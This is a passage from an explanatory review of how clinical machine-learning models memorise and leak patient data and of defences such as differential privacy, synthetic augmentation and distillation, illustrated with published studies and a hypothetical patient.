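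Individual cases are just as ambiguous. One 48-year-old came to the emergency department with a history of falls and left soon afterwards, and 31% of the model's continuations included alcohol abuse. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged this as suspicious because nothing in the record pointed to alcohol, but heavy drinking is a common cause of falls. When the researchers changed the ages of two flagged patients and ran the model again, the predictions stayed similar at neighbouring ages, which suggests the model had learned a general trend. Memorisation would have been more likely if the predicted probabilities had dropped sharply when the age changed by a year.

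Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, compared patients in the training data with other patients throughout. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and examined it early in training, again when its error on held-out patients was lowest, and at the end of training.

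In the first test, the model received up to 400 tokens of a patient's record and had to reproduce the next 100. Accuracy rose with more context, whether or not the patient was in the training data. With 320 to 400 tokens of context, the two later versions were 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for training patients than for other patients. That is less than one extra correct token in 100, far too little to tell whether a particular patient was in the training data, unless the gain is concentrated in a few patients.

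The second test looked for depression diagnoses. For each of 300 training patients and 300 others with depression, Stibbe and colleagues submitted the shortest opening that matched no other record in the training data. They generated 20 continuations per patient and counted those containing the diagnosis. The table shows the results for the version with the lowest error on held-out patients:

| Patients | In the training data | Not in the training data |
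|---|---|---|
| With depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model predicted depression more often for patients who had it, but being in the training data made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference among patients with depression ran from −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points. This does not rule out a few serious leaks. If the model had memorised the diagnosis of three of the 300 training patients and predicted it every time, the prediction rate would have risen by only about 0.8 points.

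The openings were also kept short to limit medical clues, and each continuation stopped after 1,000 tokens. In about a third of patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared after that point. An attacker with more of the record might do better, but it would then be harder to tell memorisation from medical inference.

### Random labels planted in the training data

Stibbe and colleagues avoided this ambiguity with canaries, random pieces of information that a developer plants in the training data to see whether the model memorises them. They trained a second model on the same patients but added a label to the end of each patient's record, choosing half at random to get A and giving the rest B. Nothing in Helen's lactate values or drug doses could reveal her label, so a model can only predict it by having memorised something about her.

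The test gives the model her whole history and compares the probabilities of the two labels:

score = 2 × (probability of the correct label) − 1

A score of 0 means the model has no preference between A and B. If it gives A a probability of 55% and B 45%, Helen's score is 0.10. Some patients will have positive scores by chance, but without memorisation about as many should have negative scores of the same size, so the difference between the two groups measures how much the model has memorised.

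The recovery AUC in the table is the probability that the model favours A more strongly for a random patient with label A than for one with label B:

| Model | Training patients | Recovery AUC, training patients | Recovery AUC, other patients | Training patients above 0.5 | Training patients below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 228,508 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest held-out error | 228,508 | 0.549 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
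| End of training | 228,508 | 0.548 | 0.498 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliberately overfitted | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 979 | 2 |

The overfitted model shows that the test can detect strong memorisation. In the full model, memorisation was widespread but weak. At the lowest held-out error, 30,529 training patients scored above 0.1 and 22,311 scored below −0.1, a difference equal to 3.6% of all training patients. The average probability of the correct label was only 50.4%.

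These counts cover every training patient, so they are more informative than an average. Only one of 228,508 patients scored above 0.5, and chance could explain that, since another scored below −0.5. If the model had firmly memorised the labels of a few hundred patients, the table would show it.

The weak result is more likely due to the model's small size than to a lack of repetition. The model had about 217 parameters per patient and 290 million tokens to fit, which left little capacity for arbitrary labels. If every training step used 128 full stretches of 2,048 tokens, the best version had gone through the data about 500 times.

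A random label may also be harder to memorise than a real event. It is a single token at the end of a history that averages 1,269 tokens, and it is unrelated to the rest. Helen's unusual response to a lymphoma drug might leave a stronger trace, because it affects many later measurements. Stibbe and colleagues also note that the canary results apply to the second model, not the original. But the two models had almost the same average AUC on five hospital prediction tasks (0.815 and 0.817), so the labels probably changed little else.

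### A model that answers questions about patients

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked Llemr, a language model that answers questions about MIMIC-IV records. They compared its loss on 10,000 question-answer pairs from its training data with its loss on 10,000 held-out pairs. The average loss was 1.96 for members and 2.22 for non-members, but the losses overlapped so much that the attack AUC was only 0.54. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 1.5% of members.

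The AUC barely changed, at 0.54, when another language model paraphrased the questions and answers, so an attacker would not need the exact text used in training. But the test treated each question-and-answer pair separately, and an attacker who combined many questions about Helen might learn more.

### Filling in missing values

An imputation model estimates each missing value from the rest of the record, whereas Fracarolli and colleagues filled empty cells with averages. Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) attacked such models in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*. Their data were electricity readings from London households and from buildings, so the results may not carry over to patients.

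For each month-long series, they blanked out one stretch of 48 readings, had two models fill it in and calculated

ratio = loss of the target model / loss of a reference model

A low ratio suggests that the target was trained on the series. The loss allowed for small shifts in time, so a peak that had the right shape but came slightly too late did not count as a complete miss.

The table compares the attack's AUC using this ratio with its AUC using the target model's loss alone. In the fine-tuned case, developers take a model trained on public data and train it further on private data, and the attacker uses the public model as the reference.

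| Model | From scratch: loss alone | From scratch: ratio | Fine-tuned: loss alone | Fine-tuned: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAITS | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Transformer | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| iTransformer | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

An auditor who looked only at the loss would have concluded that these models leaked nothing. The high figures for fine-tuning make sense because the private data are the main difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model. A hospital that adapts a public model to its own patients would give an attacker the same advantage.

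However, the attacker had unusually good reference data. For the models trained from scratch, Taleb and colleagues made the public and private data by randomly dividing a single dataset, although they say the two had different distributions. The autoencoder's average error was a third higher on test data than on training data, but they describe overfitting as minimal.

They then tested whether an attacker could use the models to locate peaks in a hidden stretch of readings. About 75% to 80% of the peaks predicted by models trained on those households were real, compared with 40% to 45% for models trained on other households. The gap is probably inflated, because the test used only households that the membership attack had correctly identified. Still, the result suggests that a model that reveals membership may also reveal missing measurements.

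### Why did the forecasting models leak more?

The contrast depends partly on the forecasting model. The attack on the eICU model had an AUC of at least about 0.58, only a little better than the attack on Llemr. The difference is larger for the MIMIC-III model, where the attack's AUC was at least about 0.74.

Overfitting is the most plausible reason, because Fracarolli and colleagues trained until the error on their training data stopped falling. Stibbe and colleagues had about eight times as many patients as there were training stays for the MIMIC-III forecasting model. Their model's error on held-out patients was still falling until late in training. Their final version was not a severe test of overfitting either, because the learning rate had reached its minimum by step 500,000 of 734,000.

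The form of the data may also affect leakage. Stibbe and colleagues' history model replaced each measurement with one of ten ranges, so two patients with slightly different lactate values could have the same token. The forecasting models predicted the values themselves, so their loss can reflect small differences that the ranges remove.

The attacker had much less access to the generators. A generator might fit Helen's record better because it was trained on that record, but an attacker who has only the synthetic stays cannot measure the fit. Zhumagambetov and colleagues left out attacks that use the generator's parameters, so their results do little to show that a hospital could safely publish the generator itself.

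The forecasting models leaked even to the simplest attack, so attack strength does not explain the contrast. But it does limit what the null results for EHRMamba2 and Llemr can show, because those tests used no reference models. Llemr's developers had fine-tuned it from a general-purpose language model, and the reference-model attack on electricity data worked best in that situation.

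## Can differential privacy protect patients and keep the model useful?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an analysis reveals. Analysts enforce it by adding enough random noise to hide any one person's effect. Suppose a hospital publishes the average lactate of n patients, counting any value above 20 mmol/L as 20. Replacing Helen Marsh with another patient can move the average by at most 20/n. Noise with an average size of 20/(n × ε) hides that change, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection. With 20,000 patients and ε = 1, the noise is about 0.001 mmol/L, too little for a doctor to notice. If only five patients took Helen's lymphoma drug, the noise in their average is about 4 mmol/L with the same ε, which makes the average useless.

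For a trained model, the noise goes into the training. Tran, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *An exponential mechanism based on quadratic approximations for fine-tuning machine learning models*, give the standard definition. Take two training sets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(model falls in S, trained on one set) ≤ e^ε × P(model falls in S, trained on the other) + δ

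whichever of the two sets comes first. The δ (delta) allows for a small chance of failure. It has to be very small, because a program that published one random patient's whole record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

### What epsilon means for an attacker

Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to label Helen a member. The probability of ending up in S is the attack's true-positive rate if her record was in the training data and its false-positive rate if it was not. The definition therefore becomes

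TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If δ is zero, the TPR/FPR ratio cannot exceed e^ε. This holds for every attack, including future attacks and those that use hundreds of reference models or the model's weights. The same inequality applied to "non-member" labels also limits the attack AUC to e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest possible TPR/FPR ratio | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible attack AUC |
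|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 0.95 |
| 8 | 2,981 | over 99.9% | over 0.999 |

With differential privacy at ε = 1, an attacker who initially sees a 1% chance that a patient's record was in the training data can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. At ε = 8, the limit rises to about 97%, although real attacks usually fall well short of it.

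Auditors can also use the inequality to calculate a lower bound on ε from an attack's result. The threshold attack on the MIMIC-III forecasting model had a ratio of 3.55, whose natural logarithm is 1.27. Leaving aside sampling error, no training method with δ = 0 and an ε below 1.27 could have produced that result. A low ratio does not establish a low ε. The eICU model's ratio of 1.32 gives a lower bound of 0.28, but that model had no privacy guarantee, and a stronger attack might have had a much higher ratio.

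### Training with clipping and noise

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on them. The adjustment that a record calls for is its gradient. DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy, changes this procedure:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
2. Calculate each record's gradient separately.
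3. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the gradients, then add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to the total for every weight.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, adjust the weights and repeat, keeping a running total of the privacy cost.

Fracarolli and colleagues used a clipping bound of C = 2 and a noise multiplier of σ = 1.1, so the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 2.2. If the window containing Helen's collapse had a gradient of length 10, clipping would reduce it to 2, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise on a single weight. A pattern shared by 1,000 patients in the batch could contribute a gradient of length up to 2,000.

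Large models are harder to train this way because every weight receives noise. With a million weights, the noise has a total length of about 2.2 × √1,000,000, or 2,200, which is more than a batch of 1,000 patients can contribute. With nine weights, the noise has a length of about 6.6. Larger batches help because the patients' contributions add up while the noise stays the same. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, therefore recommends much larger batches than in ordinary training.

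Calculating every gradient separately is also slow. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) reports that one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training.

### A window or a patient?

Differential privacy protects one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If a record is one window, the guarantee compares a model trained on all of Helen's windows with a model trained on all but one of them, but an attacker wants to know whether any of her windows were in the training data.

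For a patient with k windows, the guarantee weakens to k × ε. Cutting the MIMIC-III stays into overlapping windows produced about 16 per stay, which gives:

| ε for one window | Highest ratio for one window | ε for a patient with 16 windows | Highest ratio for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 1.06 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 8 | 2,981 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 16 | 8.9 million |

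Helen has eleven windows, seven from her 72-hour stay and four from her later 60-hour stay, so a window-level ε of 1 becomes 11 for her. The δ grows too. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001 for each window, the δ for 16 windows is more than 1, and the inequality no longer guarantees any privacy. This is the worst case, in which all 16 windows push the model in the same direction. It is plausible because neighbouring windows share most of their hours.

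The bound on ε implied by the ratio of 3.55 also depends on whether ε is defined per patient or per window. Because Fracarolli and colleagues divided the data by patient, only member windows had neighbouring windows from the same patient in the training data. The ratio therefore rules out a patient-level ε below 1.27 but only a window-level ε below about 0.08.

A developer can protect whole patients by sampling patients instead of windows, combining the gradients from each patient's windows, and clipping each combined gradient once. Keeping only one window per patient is simpler but wastes data.

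Forecasting causes a further problem, which Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*. The usual privacy calculation for DP-SGD relies on each record having only a small chance of entering a batch. With 48-hour windows starting every four hours, one lactate value can appear in 12 windows, as input in some and as the value to be forecast in others. Developers underestimate the leak if they ignore this overlap and overestimate it if they assume that every window contains every sensitive value.

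Schuchardt and colleagues proved that drawing one random window per series in each pass leaks least. For one measurement, the protection also depends on the chance that the window contains it, which is at most

r = window length / (series length − forecast length + 1)

For a year of daily figures and 48-day windows (half input, half forecast), r is 48/342, or 14%. For Helen's 72-hour stay, r is 48/49, or 98%, so choosing the window at random adds almost no protection. If the aim is to protect her whole stay, it adds none, because every window comes from that stay.

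### How much accuracy did hospital models lose?

An early test gave discouraging results. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, trained models on the first 24 hours of 21,877 MIMIC-III stays and on chest X-rays from another collection. The table shows the models' prediction AUC, which for mortality is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor.

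| Task | Model | No protection | ε above 100,000 | Strong protection | ε under strong protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Death in intensive care | Recurrent network | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Stay over three days | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Stay over three days | Recurrent network | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
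| Start of blood-pressure drugs | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Start of blood-pressure drugs | Convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | Convolutional network | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the losses for mortality as 22% and 26%, but these are percentage points. Since 0.5 is chance, the recurrent network lost about 90% of its ability to rank patients. They attribute this loss to the rarity of deaths, because clipping and noise suppress what a model can learn from a small group. Differential privacy also removed much of the helpful influence that Black patients in the training data had on predictions for other Black patients.

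Fracarolli and colleagues tested DP-SGD on their forecasting models. The threshold attack then did no better than chance, with a TPR/FPR ratio of 0.99 on MIMIC-III and 1.00 on eICU, but the average test error rose by 47% on both, from 0.51 to 0.74 and from 0.56 to 0.82. The errors are in squared standard deviations, so a model that always forecast the average would have an error of about 1. The protected model kept only about half of the original model's improvement over that baseline on MIMIC-III, and about 40% on eICU.

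Even so, this model has no overall privacy guarantee, because Fracarolli and colleagues had trained its embedding layer without differential privacy. This layer turns each hour's measurements into the numbers the rest of the network uses. The privacy losses of the model's parts add up, and the embedding layer's loss has no upper bound. The researchers report no ε, so their evidence for privacy is that the simplest attack failed, and that attack can miss patients whom a likelihood-ratio attack would identify.

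The results at first seem more encouraging in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (Tertulino, 2025), which used MIMIC-IV to simulate five hospital units that train a model together by sharing updates to its weights instead of records. None of the five is an intensive care unit, and only about 2% of the patients died in hospital.

| Measure | Without protection | With DP-SGD |
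|---|---|---|
| Prediction AUC | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.255 | 0.215 |
| Precision (share of alarms followed by death) | 22% | 14% |
| Recall (share of deaths with an alarm) | 44% | 67% |
| F1 score | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Training time | 8 minutes | 34 minutes |

The protected model ranked patients almost as well overall, but staff would see about seven alarms for each death instead of four or five. Part of this change comes from a different alarm cut-off, which also caught more deaths. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs, fell by 16%. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

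The ε ranged from 1.19 for the emergency department, the largest unit, to 9.12 for the maternity unit. Each ε applies to a single row of the training table, but one patient could influence many rows. This is because Tertulino had first balanced the data by creating artificial deaths, each a blend of two real ones. In the emergency department, this turned roughly 6,000 training deaths into about 250,000 rows, so an average patient who died influenced some 80 artificial rows. The privacy guarantee for that patient is therefore far weaker than an ε of 1.19.

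In 2026, Tran and colleagues trained a linear mortality model on 15,000 eICU stays and then adapted it to 15,000 MIMIC-IV stays with differential privacy. Half the patients in each set had died, and the model used 200 diagnosis, procedure and drug codes. Adapting it with DP-SGD brought no clear improvement at any ε they tried. Their own method draws new weights at random near the old ones, favouring those with a low loss. It beat the unadapted eICU model only at ε = 5 and above, where the guarantee allows a probability ratio of up to 148. At smaller ε, which gives stronger protection, a hospital would have done as well using the eICU model unchanged.

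### Protection for single records and for whole patients

Knolle and colleagues repeated part of their patient-by-patient audit on models trained with DP-SGD, using ECGs and mammograms but not emergency records. Stronger protection lowered the attack AUC of the most exposed patients. At ε = 1, some patients still had attack AUCs above the limit implied by the guarantee. This is possible because the guarantee covered single records and many patients had several.

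Chance may explain some of these cases. The noise in DP-SGD gives stronger protection than the worst case in the first table, and by a rough calculation the limit for one mammogram is about 0.57 when ε = 1. With 18 mammograms per patient and 200 models, chance alone could raise a patient's highest estimate to around that level. Only estimates well above the limit are good evidence that record-level protection failed a patient.

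The follow-up by Knolle and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on ECGs from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data and on a larger collection from Massachusetts General Hospital. With record-level protection at ε = 1, training on patients' earlier ECGs still detectably changed the predictions for a substantial share of their later ECGs. At the weakest settings, the largest changes exceeded 40 percentage points.

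For patient-level protection, they kept only each patient's latest training ECG. The table shows how many later ECGs then had a detectable change:

| ε for each patient | Boston collection | Massachusetts General collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 |

An ε of 1,000 gives no useful privacy guarantee, but these models leaked far less than the theory allows. A hospital might therefore get real protection by adding a little noise, though it would have to rely on tests rather than a mathematical proof. The training ECGs themselves were less safe. In the Boston collection, 74,070 of them showed a detectable change at ε = 1,000, which a membership inference attack could exploit.

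Keeping one ECG per patient also removed about 70% of the training data, which may explain part of the fall in memorisation. Having less data certainly contributed to the loss of accuracy, which grew as ε shrank. Knolle and colleagues think they overestimated that loss, both for this reason and because they tuned the training settings only at ε = 100.

A patient-level guarantee may not fully protect someone the hospital has registered twice under different numbers, because the training program would treat that person as two patients. Records from close relatives with similar inherited heart conditions can weaken the protection in much the same way.

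### Is the loss of accuracy inevitable?

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for patients whom a model can predict only by memorising them. In the earlier example, models trained without Helen's record predicted her outcome correctly 20% of the time, and models trained with it 95%. A patient-level ε of 1 limits the second figure to 2.7 × 20%, or 54%. The model will also predict the outcome of another patient like her less well than it could have. Tuning cannot remove this loss, because the purpose of the guarantee is to prevent memorisation.

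This argument does not explain most of the losses measured so far. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, the X-ray model fell from 0.84 to 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, and the recurrent network for mortality fell from 0.79 to 0.59 at about 159,000. Such values allow unlimited memorisation, so meeting the privacy guarantee cannot have required these losses. Clipping, or training settings poorly suited to it, is a more likely cause, and may also explain the losses in the forecasting models. When Fracarolli and colleagues raised the noise on MIMIC-III from σ = 1.1 to σ = 8, about seven times as much, the error rose only from 0.74 to 0.83, and not steadily. They did not test noise below 1.1, which might have stopped the threshold attack with less loss of accuracy.

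At the same ε, accuracy also depends on the training method. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of training a model to assign diagnosis codes to clinical notes. The attack AUC was 0.565 without differential privacy and about 0.5 for every private method at ε between 2 and 6. The best method trained two large models privately and used them to train a smaller one. At ε = 6, the smaller model was 8.7% more accurate than one trained privately from the start, but training took 38 to 49 hours instead of 5 to 10.

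More data should also help, as in the lactate example, where the noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of patients. Suriyakumar and colleagues concluded otherwise because their X-ray model did worst despite having five times as many examples as the MIMIC-III models. But the X-ray and MIMIC-III models also differed in task and network. Training the same mortality model on 20,000 and then 100,000 stays would be a fairer test.

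Pre-training on other data reduces how much the model must learn from the protected patients. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports that, for privately trained chest X-ray models, the kind of images used in pre-training mattered more than the pre-training method. Pre-training on medical data can also shift the risk to the patients in that data. If a hospital privately adapts a model pre-trained on eICU data, the privacy guarantee covers only the hospital's own patients. One model in the X-ray study avoided this problem because it was trained with DP-SGD in both stages, with an ε of 7.93 for each X-ray in pre-training.

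Tuning also weakens privacy, because every trial run uses the patients' data and the developer's choice of settings can reveal something about them. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their ε values do not account for this. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on public records such as eICU before training on the hospital's own patients.

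## What else can a hospital do before releasing a model?

DP-SGD stopped the threshold attack on the intensive-care forecasting models but raised their average error by 47%. To find a defence that increased error less, Fracarolli and colleagues tried training the models partly on synthetic patients. A hospital can also release a copy trained on the original model's predictions rather than directly on patient records, stop training earlier, or show users less of the model's output. None of these measures has a mathematical guarantee of privacy. A hospital can judge them only by attacking the protected model, and if the attack is weak, an inadequate defence will appear to work.

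### Training on synthetic examples

The forecasting model's embedding layer turns Helen Marsh's first 24 hours into a grid of 24 rows with no empty cells. This grid is easier to alter than her chart. Fracarolli and colleagues made synthetic examples by altering such grids in three ways.

The simplest, MixUp, blends the grids of two patients:

new grid = w × Helen's grid + (1 − w) × the other patient's grid

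The program mixes Helen's grid with another patient's, and draws Helen's share, w, at random between 0 and 1. If w is 0.7, the mixed grid is 70% Helen's and the model has to forecast her real next 24 hours. If w is below 0.5, the model has to forecast the other patient's next 24 hours.

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) starts from one patient's grid and searches for a version with a low value of

g = −[a × loss + (1 − a) × m]

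Here m is 1 if the threshold attack would label the altered grid a member and 0 if not, and a sets the balance between the two terms. A high loss means the model can learn something from the example, which should help it with new patients. An example labelled a member could distract an attacker. These two aims conflict because an example whose loss is too high is no longer labelled a member. With a = 0.75 and a cut-off of 0.40, g is −0.54 for a loss of 0.39 and −0.31 for a loss of 0.41, but it falls to −0.60 for a loss of 0.80. The search therefore favours examples with losses just below the cut-off or far above it.

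Because m jumps between 0 and 1, ordinary calculus cannot show which way to move. ZOO finds out by trial:

1. Pick three random directions in which to change the grid.
2. Move the grid a distance d forwards and backwards along each direction u, and calculate g at both points.
3. Update the grid with the formula below, in which λ sets the step size.
4. Repeat until the grid has moved ten times.

new grid = old grid − λ × average of [(g forwards − g backwards) / 2d] × u

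ZOO-PCA changes grids only in the directions in which patients' grids vary most. It finds these directions by principal component analysis (PCA), and Fracarolli and colleagues kept enough of them to explain 70% of the variation. They suspect that purely random changes can produce grids unlike any patient's.

Each round added 32,000 synthetic examples, and the model then trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic ones. The researchers kept a new version only if the TPR/FPR ratio and the error on held-out patients were each no more than 0.5% above the best so far, and the ratio plus three times the error had not risen.

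In the table, the TPR is the reported ratio multiplied by the reported FPR:

| Dataset | Synthetic examples | Test error | TPR | FPR | TPR/FPR ratio | TPR − FPR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | None | 0.505 | 66% | 19% | 3.55 | 48 |
| MIMIC-III | MixUp | 0.492 | 62% | 19% | 3.23 | 43 |
| MIMIC-III | ZOO | 0.495 | 83% | 41% | 1.99 | 41 |
| MIMIC-III | ZOO-PCA | 0.500 | 92% | 64% | 1.43 | 27 |
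| eICU | None | 0.560 | 68% | 51% | 1.32 | 16 |
| eICU | MixUp | 0.552 | 65% | 50% | 1.29 | 15 |
| eICU | ZOO | 0.558 | 81% | 69% | 1.17 | 12 |
| eICU | ZOO-PCA | 0.561 | 87% | 77% | 1.13 | 10 |

### Did the synthetic examples hide the training patients?

ZOO-PCA lowered the ratio of the attack's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate (FPR) without raising the forecast error, but the attack identified 92% of the MIMIC-III training windows, up from 66%. The ratio fell because the attack also labelled 64% of the test windows as members, up from 19%. At an FPR of 64%, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.64, or 1.56, however much the model leaks.

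Much of the change may come from the cut-off, which Fracarolli and colleagues set at the average training error over real and synthetic examples together. ZOO searches for synthetic examples with a high loss. These examples raise the average, so more windows fall below it even if the model's errors on real patients are unchanged. The best results came from high values of a, which give the most weight to the loss.

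In a rough calculation that assumes attack scores follow bell curves of equal width, flagging 92% of training windows and 64% of test windows puts the two groups 1.02 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.31 for the original model. An attacker could tighten the cut-off until it again flagged only 19% of test windows. It would still flag 55% of training windows, a ratio of 2.9, so most of the drop in that ratio from 3.55 to 1.43 would disappear.

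Real losses may not follow bell curves, and the published curves of TPR against FPR are more encouraging. Fracarolli and colleagues report that synthetic examples substantially lowered the ratio of TPR to FPR at low FPRs, and that the curve for ZOO runs close to the diagonal that represents random guessing. They give no attack AUC or figures for particular FPRs, and the curves have logarithmic axes, which make ZOO's TPR of 83% and FPR of 41% look close together. An attacker with a strict cut-off probably does worse than before, but the attack AUC for the ZOO-PCA model on MIMIC-III is still at least about 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the original model.

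A "non-member" label even became more informative. Only 8% of the MIMIC-III training windows now receive it, compared with 36% of the test windows. The label therefore multiplies the odds of membership by 0.23, down from about 0.42 for the original model.

The researchers also used the success of the same attack to select and evaluate their models, and they did not test an attack that uses reference models. An attacker could train reference models on synthetic examples too, some with Helen's record and some without it, and compare their losses on her record with the target model's loss. Raising the average training error would not affect that comparison. ZOO also leaves the forecast hours unchanged, so every synthetic example made from Helen's stay trains the model on her real later measurements again.

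### The dispute over augmentation

Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training data. With photographs, developers usually flip or shift the image. Fracarolli and colleagues cite work by Alexandre Sablayrolles and others in which augmentation weakened loss-based attacks by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy.

Critics reply that an attacker can use the altered copies too. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) proposes attacks that combine evidence from all the altered copies of a record. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), training on altered copies made a classifier of photographs more accurate and weakened attacks based on its confidence. But it strengthened an attack that checked whether the model also classified altered copies correctly, because the model had been trained on those copies.

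*Membership-Doctor* (2022) tested attacks of this kind on six datasets. These attacks did better than ordinary ones, but models trained with augmentation still leaked less than models trained without it. Kaya and Dumitras (2021) tested seven augmentation methods on three image tasks in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?* and found that augmentation chosen to improve accuracy did not reduce the risk. Stronger augmentation reduced the risk but lowered accuracy, and its effect resembled that of training for less time.

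The results may differ because the studies used different attacks and strengths of augmentation. None of them tested hourly hospital records. ZOO alters the grids inside the model, so an attacker who can only get scores from the model cannot submit the altered copies, though someone with the weights could. Fracarolli and colleagues consider their synthetic examples a fair distraction because the examples match no real input. But Helen's privacy depends on whether an attacker can recognise her record, so false alarms about other people protect her only if the attacker cannot distinguish them from a correct match to her record.

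The comparison with shorter training matters most for ZOO-PCA, because the unprotected models had trained until they stopped improving on the training data. Stopping when error on held-out patients was lowest might produce a model that leaks as little as the ZOO-PCA model, with far less work, but nobody has published that comparison.

### Releasing a student instead of its teacher

In distillation, a hospital trains one model, the teacher, on its private records and uses it to label records already available to researchers. The hospital then trains a second model, the student, to reproduce those labels and releases only the student.

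In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, Kenneth Kehl and colleagues did this with records from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Their teacher models learned to find outcomes, such as whether a cancer was progressing, in imaging reports and oncologists' notes. The teachers then labelled 217,642 imaging reports and 141,377 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV for the student models. The students had AUCs above 0.90 for every outcome, both at Dana-Farber and at a cancer centre in New York.

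The evidence on privacy is much weaker. In the membership test, the attack AUC was 0.71 against the overfitted teacher mentioned earlier and 0.55 against its student (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.66). But that student had failed to learn and gave practically the same answer for every note, so it could reveal nothing about the training patients and would have been useless to a doctor. The researchers report no attack on the accurate students, which are the ones a hospital would release.

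In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used a version of LiRA to attack student models. They tested it on photographs, text, shopping records and the Texas hospital discharge records used in early research on membership inference. Distillation reduced the average risk, but many of the teacher's training records remained almost as exposed as they were without it. For 5% of the Texas records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points.

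Records can leak this way because a teacher's training affects its answers about other people. If the teacher learned from Helen's record to associate a lymphoma drug with danger, it may give a higher risk to a public patient who took the same drug, and the student will copy that higher estimate. Jagielski and colleagues showed the effect with a photograph of a red parrot. From a model's answers about ten other images, only two of them birds, they could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training data.

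One recommended safeguard is to remove near-copies of the teacher's records from the student's data. This would matter especially if the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC used MIMIC text to distil its own models, because the same patients could appear in both the teacher's and the student's data. Distillation also gives little protection to the student's training records, so it partly moves the risk from the hospital's patients to those in MIMIC.

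Student models can also leak when every record they learn from is artificial. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested a method in which the teacher labels images made by a generator. On average, it seemed to be one of the most private of the five defences they tested. They then mislabelled 500 photographs to imitate the most exposed real ones. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 72% of the mislabelled photographs that had been in the teacher's training data.

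Kehl and colleagues suggest a stronger version of distillation called PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). Several hospitals each train a teacher model, and the teachers jointly label the public records, with noise added to each combined label. The noise can provide a differential privacy guarantee, which ordinary distillation lacks.

### Stopping early and showing less

Early stopping often improves accuracy, so a hospital has little reason not to use it. But it is not enough by itself, since attackers could still tell which patients were in the training data of the EEG forecasting models described earlier, which used it. Aerni and colleagues tested a related method that pushes the training loss back up whenever it falls below a fixed floor. LiRA still identified roughly 30% or more of the planted photographs at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

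*Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of restricting access by attacking models like LORIS. LORIS is a logistic regression that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy, and anyone can use it on a US government website. The attacker already has the records of six groups of patients, ranging from 35 to 964 people, and tries to tell which groups a model was trained on. This is easier than telling whether it was trained on one particular person's records.

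The table shows how often the attack was right, with 50% as chance. In the last row, the attacker had to tell whether the developers had added the group of 35 to the group of 964:

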